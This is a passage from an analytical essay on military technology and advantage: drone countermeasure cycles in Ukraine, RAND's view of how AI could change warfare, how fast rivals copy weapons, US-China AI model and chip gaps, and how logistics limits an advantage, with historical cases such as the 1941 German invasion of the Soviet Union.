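Later loss data support Cohen on how soldiers die. *Innovation and Adaptation* (Bolton and Nagl, 2026), a study of the war's third year, attributes more than 60% of the losses of front-line systems to drones. *AI is making huge changes in how wars are fought*, a Fox News opinion piece, puts drones' share of Russian battlefield casualties at 96% in March 2026 and says that Ukrainian drones killed or seriously injured more than 240,000 Russian soldiers in 2025. Counts of enemy casualties are unreliable, and 96% may well be too high. Even so, Biddle's estimate that artillery caused about 85% of casualties is out of date.

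A weapon's share of casualties does not show how deadly it is, however, because drones partly replaced artillery. Bolton and Nagl note that Ukraine relied on drones because it lacked shells. Biddle's measure can be roughly applied to drones using Scharre's figure for Ukrainian production, four million a year. If those drones caused 240,000 casualties, that would be six per hundred drones, slightly fewer than the eight per hundred shells in 2023. This estimate is crude, because many of the drones only carry cameras or attack vehicles, and production is not the same as use. But it gives no sign of a sudden jump in what each weapon achieves. Drones seem to have changed the war more by being cheap, plentiful and able to follow a soldier into a trench.

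Drones have also increased the burden of staying hidden. Bolton and Nagl report that drones have pushed Russian artillery and supply dumps further from the front and that the time needed to evacuate the wounded has more than doubled. In 1918, by contrast, soldiers could usually rest a few kilometres behind the line.

The later evidence on who wins is closer to what Biddle expected. Ukraine's 2023 offensive failed against a deep, well-prepared Russian defence, and Bolton and Nagl also blame inexperienced brigades, too little mine clearing and weak air support. In August 2024, although drones were everywhere, the Ukrainians surprised the Russians in the border region of Kursk by finding weak points in their defences and by jamming and deceiving them, but could not hold the ground. According to an article in War on the Rocks, drones have so far produced only stalemate and attrition because they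 cannot take and hold ground as infantry and tanks can. Drones have made movement deadlier in this war but have not enabled either side to win it.

### One cycle of countermeasures in Ukraine

Armies respond to new weapons with countermeasures, which are devices or practices that reduce a weapon's effect. In June 2022 the United States gave Ukraine HIMARS, a mobile launcher that fires GPS-guided rockets. By August 2023, Biddle wrote, the Russians were routinely jamming the GPS signals, which made the rockets much less accurate. The launcher remained useful, but its full advantage lasted 14 months at most.

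The contest over small drones has gone through more steps. The dates are approximate because front-line units often improvised devices long before their governments ordered them.

Ukrainian units began flying racing drones with explosives attached in 2022, and both armies were using them in large numbers by the second half of 2023. The pilot steers by radio, wearing goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. In *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, a September 2024 talk, Scharre said that most drones in Ukraine were still remotely piloted and therefore completely dependent on the radio link.

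A jammer near the target drowns out the pilot's radio signal with noise on the same frequency, and the drone drifts off or crashes. Jammers were already common along the front in 2023, so radio-controlled drones had about a year before they met serious resistance. Pilots kept the drones usable by switching to frequencies that the enemy's jammers did not cover. The enemy then built new jammers, and each change typically helped for a few weeks or months.

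In the spring of 2024, Russian units introduced a more lasting answer to jamming. Their new drones unrolled a thin glass fibre, many kilometres long, that carried the pilot's commands as light, which radio jammers cannot interfere with. However, the heavy spool reduces the amount of explosives a drone can carry, and the fibre can snag on trees. Russia used these drones widely in the fighting around Kursk from that August. Ukraine was fielding its own in quantity by early 2025, so Russia had them largely to itself for less than a year. The drones still resist jamming at the end of 2026.

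Autonomous terminal guidance is another way to counter jamming. The pilot selects a target on the screen, and if the link then fails, software on the drone recognises the target in the camera image and steers towards it. Both armies tested this in 2024. Scharre reports that by June 2026 many Ukrainian drones could fly the last several hundred metres to the target on their own. A jammer that protects only the area immediately around a tank is of little use against such drones. Smoke, camouflage and decoys may still confuse the software, and a human generally has to find the target first.

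Since electronic protection no longer stops every drone, soldiers have gone back to physical barriers. Crews welded metal cages over their tanks from the beginning of the invasion, and by the spring of 2024 some Russian tanks had shed-like enclosures around them. From early 2025 both armies hung nets over important roads. Nets work equally well against drones guided by radio, fibre or computer, but they can tear, and they protect only what is underneath. Bolton and Nagl consider current counter-drone systems and battle positions insufficient, and want armies to rethink cover and concealment and use decoys routinely.

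In the war between Russia and Ukraine, a new device usually gave one side an edge for a few months to a year. Bolton and Nagl find that Russia has copied Ukraine's drone innovations and sometimes gone beyond them. But drones in general have remained effective for years because neither army has found a countermeasure that works against all of them.

### Four competitions that AI could change

In a RAND report published in January 2026, Burdette and colleagues examine whether AI would upset this back-and-forth. They divide warfare into four competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, central against dispersed command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. Homeland Security Newswire reprinted their main findings, and ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* explains the reasoning.

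On quantity, they start from Lanchester's square law, in which a force's fighting strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units:

strength = q × N²

In 1945 Germany's Me 262 jet was about nine times as lethal as the American propeller-driven P-51 Mustang. The Americans needed only three times as many aircraft to cancel that advantage, because in this calculation a force's strength rises with the square of its numbers. In the RAND example, 300 highly capable autonomous jets fight 950 simpler drones. If each jet is nine times as lethal as a drone, the jets have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones win with 950², or 902,500.

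Armies could always, in principle, offset better weapons with greater numbers, but this was usually too expensive. A robotic aircraft needs no pilot training, ejection seat or life support. Burdette and colleagues estimate that China's crewed J-20 fighter costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic aircraft resembling the experimental American XQ-58 Valkyrie would. Three such aircraft would therefore cost about 64% as much as one J-20, so quantity could become the cheaper choice.

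The result depends on the square law, which assumes that every aircraft can join the fight at once. If the jets could pick off the drones a few at a time from long range, strength would be closer to q × N. The drones would then need nine times the jets' numbers and would cost almost twice as much. The result also depends on the nine-to-one ratio, which the RAND team thinks is probably about the best any side can achieve against a sophisticated opponent. But Aschenbrenner expects AI to compress decades of military progress into a few years. At 100 to one, the drones would need ten times the jets' numbers even under the square law.

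They expect armies to hide from better sensors by using "fog of war machines", automated planners of deception described in an earlier War on the Rocks article. Such a system might schedule troop movements for when no satellite is overhead, send false radio traffic and direct hundreds of decoys. Suppose an army has 20 real missile launchers and 180 convincing fakes. An enemy that cannot tell them apart and fires 100 missiles, each at a different target, will destroy ten real launchers on average, even if every missile hits.

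The RAND team also argues that finding hidden forces will stay difficult for a mathematical reason. Combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because computers often find good approximate answers to such problems, for example when planning delivery routes. The team argues more convincingly that even a superintelligent system cannot analyse information it does not have. How much this protects hidden forces depends on whether cheap decoys can keep fooling sensors as they improve.

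Burdette and colleagues favour mission command, in which senior commanders set the goals and local units choose how to reach them, because headquarters and units at the front each know things the other does not. Faster thinking does not remove that difference, so they do not expect AI to favour either one brilliant machine directing everything or swarms that decide for themselves. Experience in Ukraine fits this view so far. Bolton and Nagl found that AI tools helped Ukrainian units around Bakhmut act on their own initiative, while centralised command hindered Russian forces that had similar tools. The competitions also affect one another, which limits what can be learned by studying them separately. For example, a thousand drones are much less useful if jamming stops them from working together.

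In cyberspace, attackers currently need to find only one flaw, while defenders must protect everything. The RAND team expects defenders to fare better in the long term because AI would write software with fewer flaws. However, an AI system that guards a network also becomes a target, and whoever takes control of it may gain the entire network. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, also for RAND, is more worried about attackers, because a shortage of human experts has done the most to keep cyberattacks from having strategic effects, and AI can relieve that shortage.

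Both could be right at different times, because an attacker can use a better model immediately while old software stays in service for years. AI companies have tried to give defenders a head start. Anthropic delayed the general release of its Mythos model and first let selected technology companies use it to find and repair flaws. Scharre cites an April 2026 estimate by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that equally strong hacking abilities would be freely available within 12 to 18 months.

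## How quickly rivals copy a technology, and why inventing it first is not enough

A rival that cannot counter a new weapon may be able to get its own. Political scientists use the term "diffusion" for the spread of a technology or practice from its first user to others. The speed of diffusion varies widely. Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, the first battleship built around a single battery of very large guns, in 1906, and Germany had a similar ship in service by 1909. The United States had a stealth attack aircraft in service in 1983, but no other country fielded a stealth combat aircraft until China did in 2017.

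### Money and organisation

Michael Horowitz, in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), explains such differences with his adoption-capacity theory. A state that wants an innovation needs money to buy or build the equipment, and armed forces that can change how they recruit, train and fight.

Horowitz (2018) adds in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that equipment only armed forces want tends to spread slowly, whereas companies around the world develop and sell anything with a large civilian market. He also writes that organisational change is hardest when it threatens what a force regards as its main job, or the officers who run it. An air force led by fighter pilots, for example, has hesitated to buy pilotless aircraft.

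The first three innovations in the table are among the cases in Horowitz's book. The last is more recent.

| Innovation | Cost | Organisational change | Who adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-big-gun battleships | High | Small | Rich navies, within a few years |
| Aircraft carriers used as airfields | High | Large | Very few navies, over decades |
| Suicide bombing | Low | Large | Newer armed groups before older ones |
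| Small attack drones | Low | Small at first | Both armies in Ukraine, within about a year |

An expensive innovation that requires few other changes usually helps forces that are already strong. A cheap one that requires a different kind of organisation can help newcomers, because the leading force has the most established habits to change.

Like Biddle's theory, this one could become circular, a danger Horowitz acknowledges in arguments about military culture. But an observer can check some of his proposed signs in advance, such as how much a force spends on research, how old it is and how broadly it defines its job.

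### Britain's aircraft carriers

Britain completed HMS Argus, the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck, in September 1918. It had money and a head start, but the Royal Navy was the best in the world at using battleships and, as Horowitz describes, wanted carriers mainly to launch planes that would spot where the battleships' shells were landing. The government had also transferred the navy's aircraft and pilots to the new Royal Air Force in 1918, and the navy did not regain full control of them until 1939.

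The technology spread easily. British instructors went to Japan in 1921 to train naval pilots, and Japan completed its first carrier the following year. The Japanese and American navies had less invested in battleships than Britain's did, and they came to use carriers to attack ships far beyond the range of any gun. HMS Illustrious, which entered service in 1940, had room for 36 aircraft, while the slightly older American carrier Yorktown could take about 90. In December 1941 Japan sent six carriers with some 400 aircraft to attack Pearl Harbor. Four months later, Japanese carrier aircraft sank HMS Hermes, the first ship designed from the start as an aircraft carrier.

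British officers recognised what carriers could do. In November 1940, 21 biplanes from Illustrious put three Italian battleships out of action in the harbour at Taranto. Illustrious carried few aircraft partly because it had an armoured deck, which made sense for a ship that would fight close to enemy airfields. Still, by 1941 the British navy, which had started first, was well behind in the number of aircraft it could send to sea and in using several carriers together.

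Carrier warfare was hard to adopt, which protected the navies that managed it. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master it and failed, and Horowitz judged in 2018 that China was only just becoming competent after two decades of work. Launching and recovering aircraft and coordinating them with other ships took long practice, which a navy could not replace by seeing what a carrier looked like.

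### The usable window

A lead is useful only from the time the leader has enough of the new weapon to matter until the time its rival catches up or finds an answer. A simple subtraction gives the length of this usable window:

usable window = time the rival needs to copy or offset − time the leader needs to field the technology at scale

Both times start on the day the leader has a working version. If the rival copies the technology, its time is its development lag plus the time it then needs to field the technology. The figures below are invented.

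| | Rival's lag | Rival's fielding time | Leader's fielding time | Usable window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short lead, slow military | 7 months | 24 months | 36 months | minus 5 months |
| Long lead, fast military | 36 months | 24 months | 12 months | 48 months |

In the first case, the rival starts seven months behind but fields the weapon five months before the inventor. In the second, only the leader's forces have the weapon for four years. If both sides field new equipment equally fast, the leader is the only side with the weapon for exactly as long as its initial lead.

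A rival can close the window sooner with a countermeasure than by copying the technology. If the rival in the second case finds a good countermeasure after 18 months, the window shrinks from four years to six months.

The calculation leaves a lot out. An army can use a new weapon in small numbers before fielding it at scale, as Ukraine did with HIMARS. The leader also keeps improving its weapons, so the rival's copies may be out of date by the time it fields them. But the rival may be only one version behind, which matters little if small technological advantages rarely decide wars. Hacking tools take almost no time to field, so even a few months' lead in them could be long enough to use.

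### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. American intelligence had thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953.

Fielding the bomb at scale took most of those four years. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948. It stored them in parts, and a team of 39 people needed two days to assemble one. In 1948 only about 30 American bombers could carry them.

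Even a much larger stockpile might not have won a war quickly. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but did not expect it to bring about a surrender or stop the Soviet army from overrunning western Europe. The Soviet army already offset some of the advantage of having atomic bombs first.

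The monopoly did have some value. The bomb may have hastened Japan's surrender, though historians disagree about how much. It also let the United States cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to 1.5 million in 1947 without leaving western Europe entirely unprotected. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, President Harry Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, although these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. The blockade continued for another ten months, and an airlift of food and coal defeated it. But Soviet forces never shot down the transport planes, perhaps partly because they feared the bomb.

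The United States could not use its nuclear monopoly to get free elections in Poland or Soviet agreement to its 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy. The bomb also did not prevent the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in 1948 or the communist victory in China in 1949. These failures are an imperfect test of a monopoly's value, because the arsenal was tiny for most of the period and Truman was reluctant to use it. A ruthless government with hundreds of bombs ready might have won more concessions.

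### The three American offset strategies

Since the 1950s, the United States has tried three times to offset an enemy's advantages with better technology.

The first offset began under President Dwight Eisenhower in 1953. Matching the size of the Soviet army would have been too expensive, so the United States threatened to answer an attack with nuclear weapons and placed thousands of them in Europe. The Soviet Union did not attack, though nobody can be sure it would have done so otherwise. In 1957 it tested a missile that could reach the United States, and by the early 1970s its nuclear arsenal was roughly equal to the American one. The American threat became less believable as the Soviet Union caught up, and had never been much use in smaller conflicts.

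The second offset dates from the mid-1970s. Harold Brown, who became defense secretary in 1977, and William Perry, who ran the Pentagon's research, backed stealth aircraft, guided weapons and sensors that could find tanks far behind the front. They planned to destroy the second wave of a Soviet invasion before it arrived. The United States never used these weapons against the Soviet army, and first used them together in a large war against Iraq in 1991. Even then, fewer than a tenth of the munitions its aircraft dropped were guided. The American lead still lasted, because Soviet industry was weak in microelectronics. Russia and China did not have comparable weapons in quantity until the 2010s. This fits Horowitz's theory well. He gives stealth as an example of a technology that few countries can imitate, because it is costly and complex and has no civilian use.

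Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the third offset in November 2014, largely because China and Russia had copied the second. It relied on AI, robots and closer cooperation between people and machines. The name fell out of use after the administration changed in 2017, but many of the projects continued. Some met resistance inside the armed forces. Horowitz blames bureaucratic politics for the failure to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself. Replicator, a 2023 programme that promised thousands of autonomous drones within two years, had delivered only hundreds by its deadline. Unlike the second offset, the third also took much of its technology from commercial companies, so rivals could buy or imitate it.

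### How far behind Chinese models are

AI models spread quickly, more like battleships than stealth aircraft. The research group Epoch AI finds that every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the trained model for anyone to download, so other countries can use them too.

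Estimates of the current gap differ mainly because the tests differ. Developers can tune a model to do well on public questions. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, October 2026) reported an analyst's finding that the best Chinese model was only 3% behind on the LiveBench tests. Later that month, the testing company Artificial Analysis revised its index, giving 60% of the weight to tests with private questions or hidden answers and more weight to practical tasks. According to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12.

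The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the same pattern when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model looked about two months behind the best American ones on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report. CAISI (2026), in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, put it about eight months behind on its own tests, some of which are not public. The smaller estimates may therefore be a poor guide to how models perform on unfamiliar work.

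Any single estimate of the lag also goes out of date quickly. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer released it on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December because no better open-weight model had replaced it. In hacking, where a lead might be put to use soonest, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind.

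The gap is so small partly because of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this to American models on a large scale since at least late 2024. The agencies say it makes development much faster and cheaper. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that several leading Chinese companies dispute that their progress depends on it. If the agencies are right, American companies are partly paying for their rivals' progress, but they have some control over how fast those rivals follow.

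It is unclear whether Chinese AI models are catching up. NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models in 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Tom's Hardware suggests the gap could now grow to nine months, because American companies have made distillation harder and the US government has restricted rentals of advanced chips in other Asian countries.

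### Why chips are harder to copy

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China's AI models as level with those of the G7 countries and their partners. It rates China ahead in energy but far behind in semiconductors and cloud computing. Within months, a company can copy much of what a model does, but chip factories need machines, materials and experience that take many years to build.

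On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had just 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Horinger's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a common unit. The largest American site had about that much capacity in August 2024, by Epoch AI's figures, so Horinger is roughly two years behind.

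It is also falling further behind. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months. If that continued, the largest site would have about 5 million H100-equivalents by early 2028, when Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000, or about 3% as many.

National figures also show a wide gap. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI, which expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. This is partly because China is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Zilan Qian argues in *Why the US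 May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that cheap power cannot make up for missing chips.

The American lead in computing power still depends on political decisions. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China, roughly a third of the country's total. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

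### Adoption or computing power

Horowitz, Scharre and Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, think that adopting AI well matters more than inventing it first. Horowitz compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which had many uses and spread widely. He notes that European armies all had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time in the mid-nineteenth century, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move and command large armies quickly. The low price of Chinese models could also matter. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that America's strategy of having the most advanced models may be losing ground to cheaper, open ones.

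Computing power or secrecy could make a lead last. Horowitz wrote in 2018 that first movers would gain more if military AI came mainly from defence research or needed more computing power than most countries could afford. Companies may also have stronger models than the public has seen, as Raschka notes, and a rival cannot distil a model it has no access to. If the best private American model were six months ahead of the best public one, and Chinese companies had nothing similar in reserve, a public lead of seven months would mean a real lead of 13. That is still short by the standards of military procurement, and keeping models private for longer would cost companies much of their income.

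These views partly concern two different things, the time a rival needs, which computing power and secrecy lengthen, and the time the leader needs, which good adoption shortens. Which matters more depends on what the armed forces want AI for. Horowitz observes that a trained system needs far less computing power to run than to create, and that the only difference between a remotely piloted Reaper drone and one that flies itself is software. China's shortage of chips will therefore do little to keep guidance software out of its drones. The shortage would matter much more if military strength came to depend on running millions of artificial researchers or hackers at once, as Aschenbrenner expects, because a rival with a perfect copy of the model would still need the data centres. It would matter even more if AI began to speed up its own development.

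When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needed to be, nobody had a clear answer. The lead has to be longer than the extra time American forces take to field a new system, plus the time they would need to achieve anything with the advantage. If the Pentagon takes a year longer than the Chinese army to field a system, a seven-month lead in AI models is not enough. A two-year lead in computing power might be enough, but only for weapons that need that much computing power and only while China cannot get the chips elsewhere.

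## Logistics: how distance and supply use up an advantage

A state that has built a new weapon in quantity still has to get it to the war and keep it working there. An army needs food, fuel and shells, and whatever carries these supplies also uses food or fuel. As the army moves farther from home, it has to spend more of its effort on supply and has less left for fighting.

### What an army consumes

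ACOUP's *Collections* (2022), a series by the historian Bret Devereaux on supply before the railways, shows how quickly soldiers and pack animals consume the supplies they carry. A soldier needs about 1.4 kg of food a day, plus 3 kg of water if there is none along the route. He can carry about ten days' food along with his weapons and equipment. A mule carries 130 kg and eats 2.25 kg of barley a day if it can also graze, so it would eat its whole load in 57 days, or in about 20 without grass.

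The mule also has to walk back. At 25 km a day, the round trip to an army 100 km away takes eight days, and the mule eats 18 kg of its load and delivers 112 kg. At 500 km it eats 90 kg and delivers 40 kg, and beyond about 720 km it delivers nothing.

Wagons extend an army's range, but each further increase takes many more of them. Devereaux cites a calculation for 30 infantrymen who find no food on the way. One wagon roughly doubles their range, from about 190 km to 390 km. Reaching 640 km takes six wagons, and doubling that distance would take more wagons than men. Armies therefore had to find most of their food locally.

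In *Supplying War* (1977), the Israeli historian Martin van Creveld argued that European armies continued living off the land until 1914. Book and Sword's *Some Thoughts on van Creveld's "Supplying War"* gives his figures for the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, in which the Prussian army used 56 rifle rounds per infantryman and 199 rounds per gun, less ammunition than it had set out with. By 1914 armies needed a constant flow of shells and spare parts, which they could not take from farms. They ran short when they advanced too far from their railways, whereas earlier armies had gone hungry when they stayed too long in one place.

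The historian John Lynn thinks van Creveld overstated a good point, partly by leaving out naval warfare and American experience. Lynn also stresses the bread that armies brought from their own stores, and calculates that fodder made up 90% of what an early modern army needed. HGW Davie, in an essay also called *Supplying War*, replies that weight alone is misleading. An army with 40,000 horses might need about 100 tonnes of food and 360 tonnes of fodder a day. If the food came from a store 80 km away and the fodder from fields 8 km away, moving the food would take nearly three-quarters of the transport work. These disputes are mostly about how far armies before 1914 lived off the land, so they do little to weaken van Creveld's claim that modern armies depend on supplies from home.

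### The culminating point

Clausewitz, in *On War* (1832), explained why most attacks weaken as they advance. The attacker has to leave troops behind to guard roads and besiege fortresses, and loses others to death and illness. It also moves further from its supply depots every day, while the defender falls back towards its own. The attack reaches its culminating point when the attacker has just enough strength left to hold what it has taken.

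Supply can produce this point without any help from the enemy. Ignoring the time needed for loading, a truck fleet delivers

tonnes per day = capacity × kilometres driven per day / (2 × distance)

Suppose an army's trucks can together carry 1,000 tonnes at a time and drive 200 km a day. They can deliver 1,000 tonnes a day when the army is 100 km away, but only 500 tonnes a day when it is 200 km away. If the army needs 500 tonnes a day to beat off a counter-attack, its culminating point is at 200 km. It can easily go further, because chasing a beaten enemy uses less ammunition and its vehicles still carry reserves. The commander may therefore not notice the shortage until the enemy counter-attacks.

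Clausewitz warned that the counterblow is usually much stronger than the original attack. An exhausted army deep in hostile country has no prepared positions and no help from the local people, so it loses most of the usual benefits of defending. But he thought some attacks could avoid this, because victories can also bring captured supplies and new allies, and the enemy may collapse before the attacker's superiority runs out, as happened in some of Napoleon's wars. A technological lead makes such a collapse more likely if it shortens the war, but less likely if the new weapons need much more supply.

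### Boulding's loss-of-strength gradient

In 1962, the economist Kenneth Boulding created a simple model of how distance affects a country's strength. *Risk Distance* (Demarest, Welch and Bartles, 2016) explains that in this model, each country is strongest at home, and its strength falls steadily as its forces move away. The rate of this fall is the loss-of-strength gradient.

Let A and B be the two sides' strengths at home, D the distance between their capitals and g the strength that each loses per kilometre. At a point x kilometres from A's capital, A has A − gx left and B has B − g(D − x). Setting the two equal gives

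x = D/2 + (A − B)/(2g)

Suppose country A has a strength of 100 and country B has 60, each loses 0.1 per kilometre from its capital, and the capitals are 1,000 km apart. They are equally strong 700 km from A's capital, where each has 30 left. If they had started equal, that point would be at 500 km, so A's lead of 40 gains it 200 km. To overpower B at B's capital, A would need a strength of more than 160, because it would lose 100 on the way and B would still have 60.

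The contest formula from the first section turns these strengths into chances of winning a battle at each distance.

| Distance from A's capital | A's strength | B's strength | A's chance at m = 1 | A's chance at m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 km | 50 | 10 | 83% | 99% |
| 600 km | 40 | 20 | 67% | 89% |
| 700 km | 30 | 30 | 50% | 50% |
| 800 km | 20 | 40 | 33% | 11% |
| 900 km | 10 | 50 | 17% | 1% |

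More decisive battles would make the boundary sharper but would not move it. If the stronger force won every battle, A would win everywhere up to 700 km and lose everywhere beyond. War could then meet the first half of the definition of winner-take-all everywhere, but A would still not get the whole prize.

The model leaves out a great deal, including bases, which make a large difference. If A could keep its full strength at a base 300 km from B's capital, it would arrive with 70 against B's 60. Demarest and colleagues report that this is why Boulding preferred stationing American forces in Europe to increasing America's total strength. But such a base needs supplies too, and usually an ally willing to host it, and allies can refuse to help. In 1986 France denied its airspace to American bombers flying from Britain to attack Libya, so they had to go around it.

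Transport by sea is so much cheaper than by land that a port across an ocean may be easier to supply than a town across a desert. Missiles lose little of their force on the way to a target, but they cannot hold ground, and an army can run out of them. The United States, for example, ran short of interceptors in the 2026 war with Iran. Borders can also limit how far an army pursues its enemy. Demarest and colleagues give the example of the Taliban, who could escape into Pakistan because American commanders were reluctant to follow them.

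According to Military Wiki, Boulding thought by 1965 that distance was losing its importance because transport for armed forces had become cheaper and weapons had much longer ranges. The same page cites a 2007 article in which K. Webb replied that such changes are temporary and that air power does not permanently remove the need for troops near the fighting. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) argues that scholars still misjudge the balance of power between states when they forget the gradient.

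Webb's side has the better argument about wars over territory. Rivals can attack ports, ships and airfields, so a cheap peacetime route may become very expensive in war. Armies also tend to use up any improvement in supply. As ACOUP points out, railways could carry far more supplies than wagons, and armies responded by adding machine guns, artillery and later tanks, which used up the extra capacity.

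### Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union, 1941

The German army that invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 won some of the largest battles in history but still ran out of strength. Megargee, in *Rejecting Catastrophe* (2019), puts the force at 3 million Germans and half a million allied troops, with 600,000 vehicles and 625,000 horses. Its objectives were 1,000 to 1,500 km away. The generals expected to win in 11 to 14 weeks, including a three-week pause, because they thought the Soviet state would collapse once they destroyed its armies near the border.

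Trucks were supposed to supply the first battles while engineers repaired the railways behind them. According to *The Influence of Railways on Military Operations in the Russo-German War 1941–1945* (2017), also by Davie, the long-distance truck fleet could carry 60,000 tonnes at a time and provide about 9 million tonne-kilometres of transport a day. The invading divisions needed 32,000 tonnes a day, so the trucks could support them up to about 300 km from a depot.

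Moscow was 1,070 km from the border. At that distance the same trucks could have delivered about 8,400 tonnes a day, roughly a quarter of what the army needed, even assuming decent roads and no breakdowns. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, quotes van Creveld's estimate that reaching Moscow by road would have taken at least ten times as many vehicles as the Germans had. In the first month, 25 to 30% of the army's transport vehicles stopped working. If the long-distance fleet suffered equally, its reach fell to about 200 km.

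The German army therefore depended on the railways. Soviet tracks were about 9 cm wider than German ones, but this probably explains less of the army's troubles than people often claim, because engineers converted the tracks quickly. By 8 August they had converted more than 16,000 km, and by the end of the month German trains were unloading at Smolensk, about two-thirds of the way to Moscow.

The bigger problem was keeping the trains running. Steam locomotives needed a depot about every 80 km for coal, water and repairs, and the retreating Soviet railwaymen had wrecked many of them. German engineers had orders to keep up with the front, so they laid track and left the depots, signals and telephones for later. Each of the three army groups was supposed to get 24 trains a day, or 72 in all, but an average of 47.5 a day crossed the border in the last four weeks of 1941. By February 1942 at least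 70% of the German locomotives were out of service.

The Red Army was falling back towards its own supplies. It lost about 40% of the rail network but only 15% of the locomotives, so it had plenty of engines for the track it still held. But Davie (2024) describes a serious shortage of shells that winter, which the Soviet command handled by strictly rationing ammunition and controlling it centrally.

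German victories continued into the autumn. The army captured more than 600,000 soldiers around Kiev in September, and the Soviets lost another million men in the first weeks of the German drive on Moscow. Then the October rain turned the roads to mud. By early November the average German infantry division was at 65% of full strength and the average armoured division at 35%. When a supply officer warned that the army could not sustain another attack, Franz Halder, the chief of the general staff, replied that war also took a little luck.

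The German attack on Moscow resumed on 15 November 1941 and stalled in early December. Winter clothing and reserves of fuel and ammunition were still in depots in Poland. The Soviets then counter-attacked with twice as many soldiers as the Germans had at the points they chose to attack. Much as Clausewitz would have predicted, the Germans had no prepared positions to fall back on, and too little fuel and too few horses to pull out their heavy guns. The Soviet offensive also lost momentum after about two months.

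The historian Russell Stolfi disputes that supply made Moscow unreachable. Quoted in a forum discussion called *The Logistics of Barbarossa (or lack of it)*, he argues that the railway to Smolensk could have supported a drive on the capital by mid-August, before Hitler sent part of the force south to Kiev. But converted track is useful only if enough trains run on it, and Davie finds in a 2017 article that even after a pause of more than a month, the army did not have the supplies to go from Smolensk to Moscow.

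The Germans failed partly because of distance and partly because the Soviet Union kept replacing its losses. They had expected to face about 200 Soviet divisions and had counted 360 by 11 August. Better supply would have brought more German soldiers to Moscow, but it would not have stopped those replacements.

### What AI and autonomy change

Software can get more use out of each truck, although it cannot shorten the distance to the front. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes predictive maintenance, in which a program compares sensor readings, such as engine temperatures and airframe strain, with past repair records so that mechanics can replace a part before it fails. Airlines already do this. The paper also lists planning supply chains and aerial refuelling routes among the military uses of AI.

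Suppose AI raises the share of trucks in working order from 70% to 90% and better routes extend the fleet's reach by another 10%. By the truck formula, the fleet could then deliver the same supplies 41% further away, at about 420 km instead of 300. If the trucks also drove themselves, for 20 hours a day instead of the 10 that human drivers managed, their reach would double to about 850 km. These figures are invented, and they are generous because the extra driving would wear out the trucks faster. Gains this large would be an enormous improvement for any army, but the German trucks of 1941 would still have fallen short of Moscow.

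Armed forces are already testing uncrewed deliveries. In August 2025, at the Northern Strike exercise in Michigan, an American National Guard soldier used a tablet to direct supply flights by a self-flying Black Hawk helicopter, which faced no enemy fire. In combat that summer, a Ukrainian brigade used heavy drones to send an electric bicycle to a soldier cut off near Siversk. Two drones failed before a third delivered the bicycle, and the soldier rode to safety. One rescue is weak evidence about average losses, but a supply service that loses many of its vehicles has to send far more than its troops consume.

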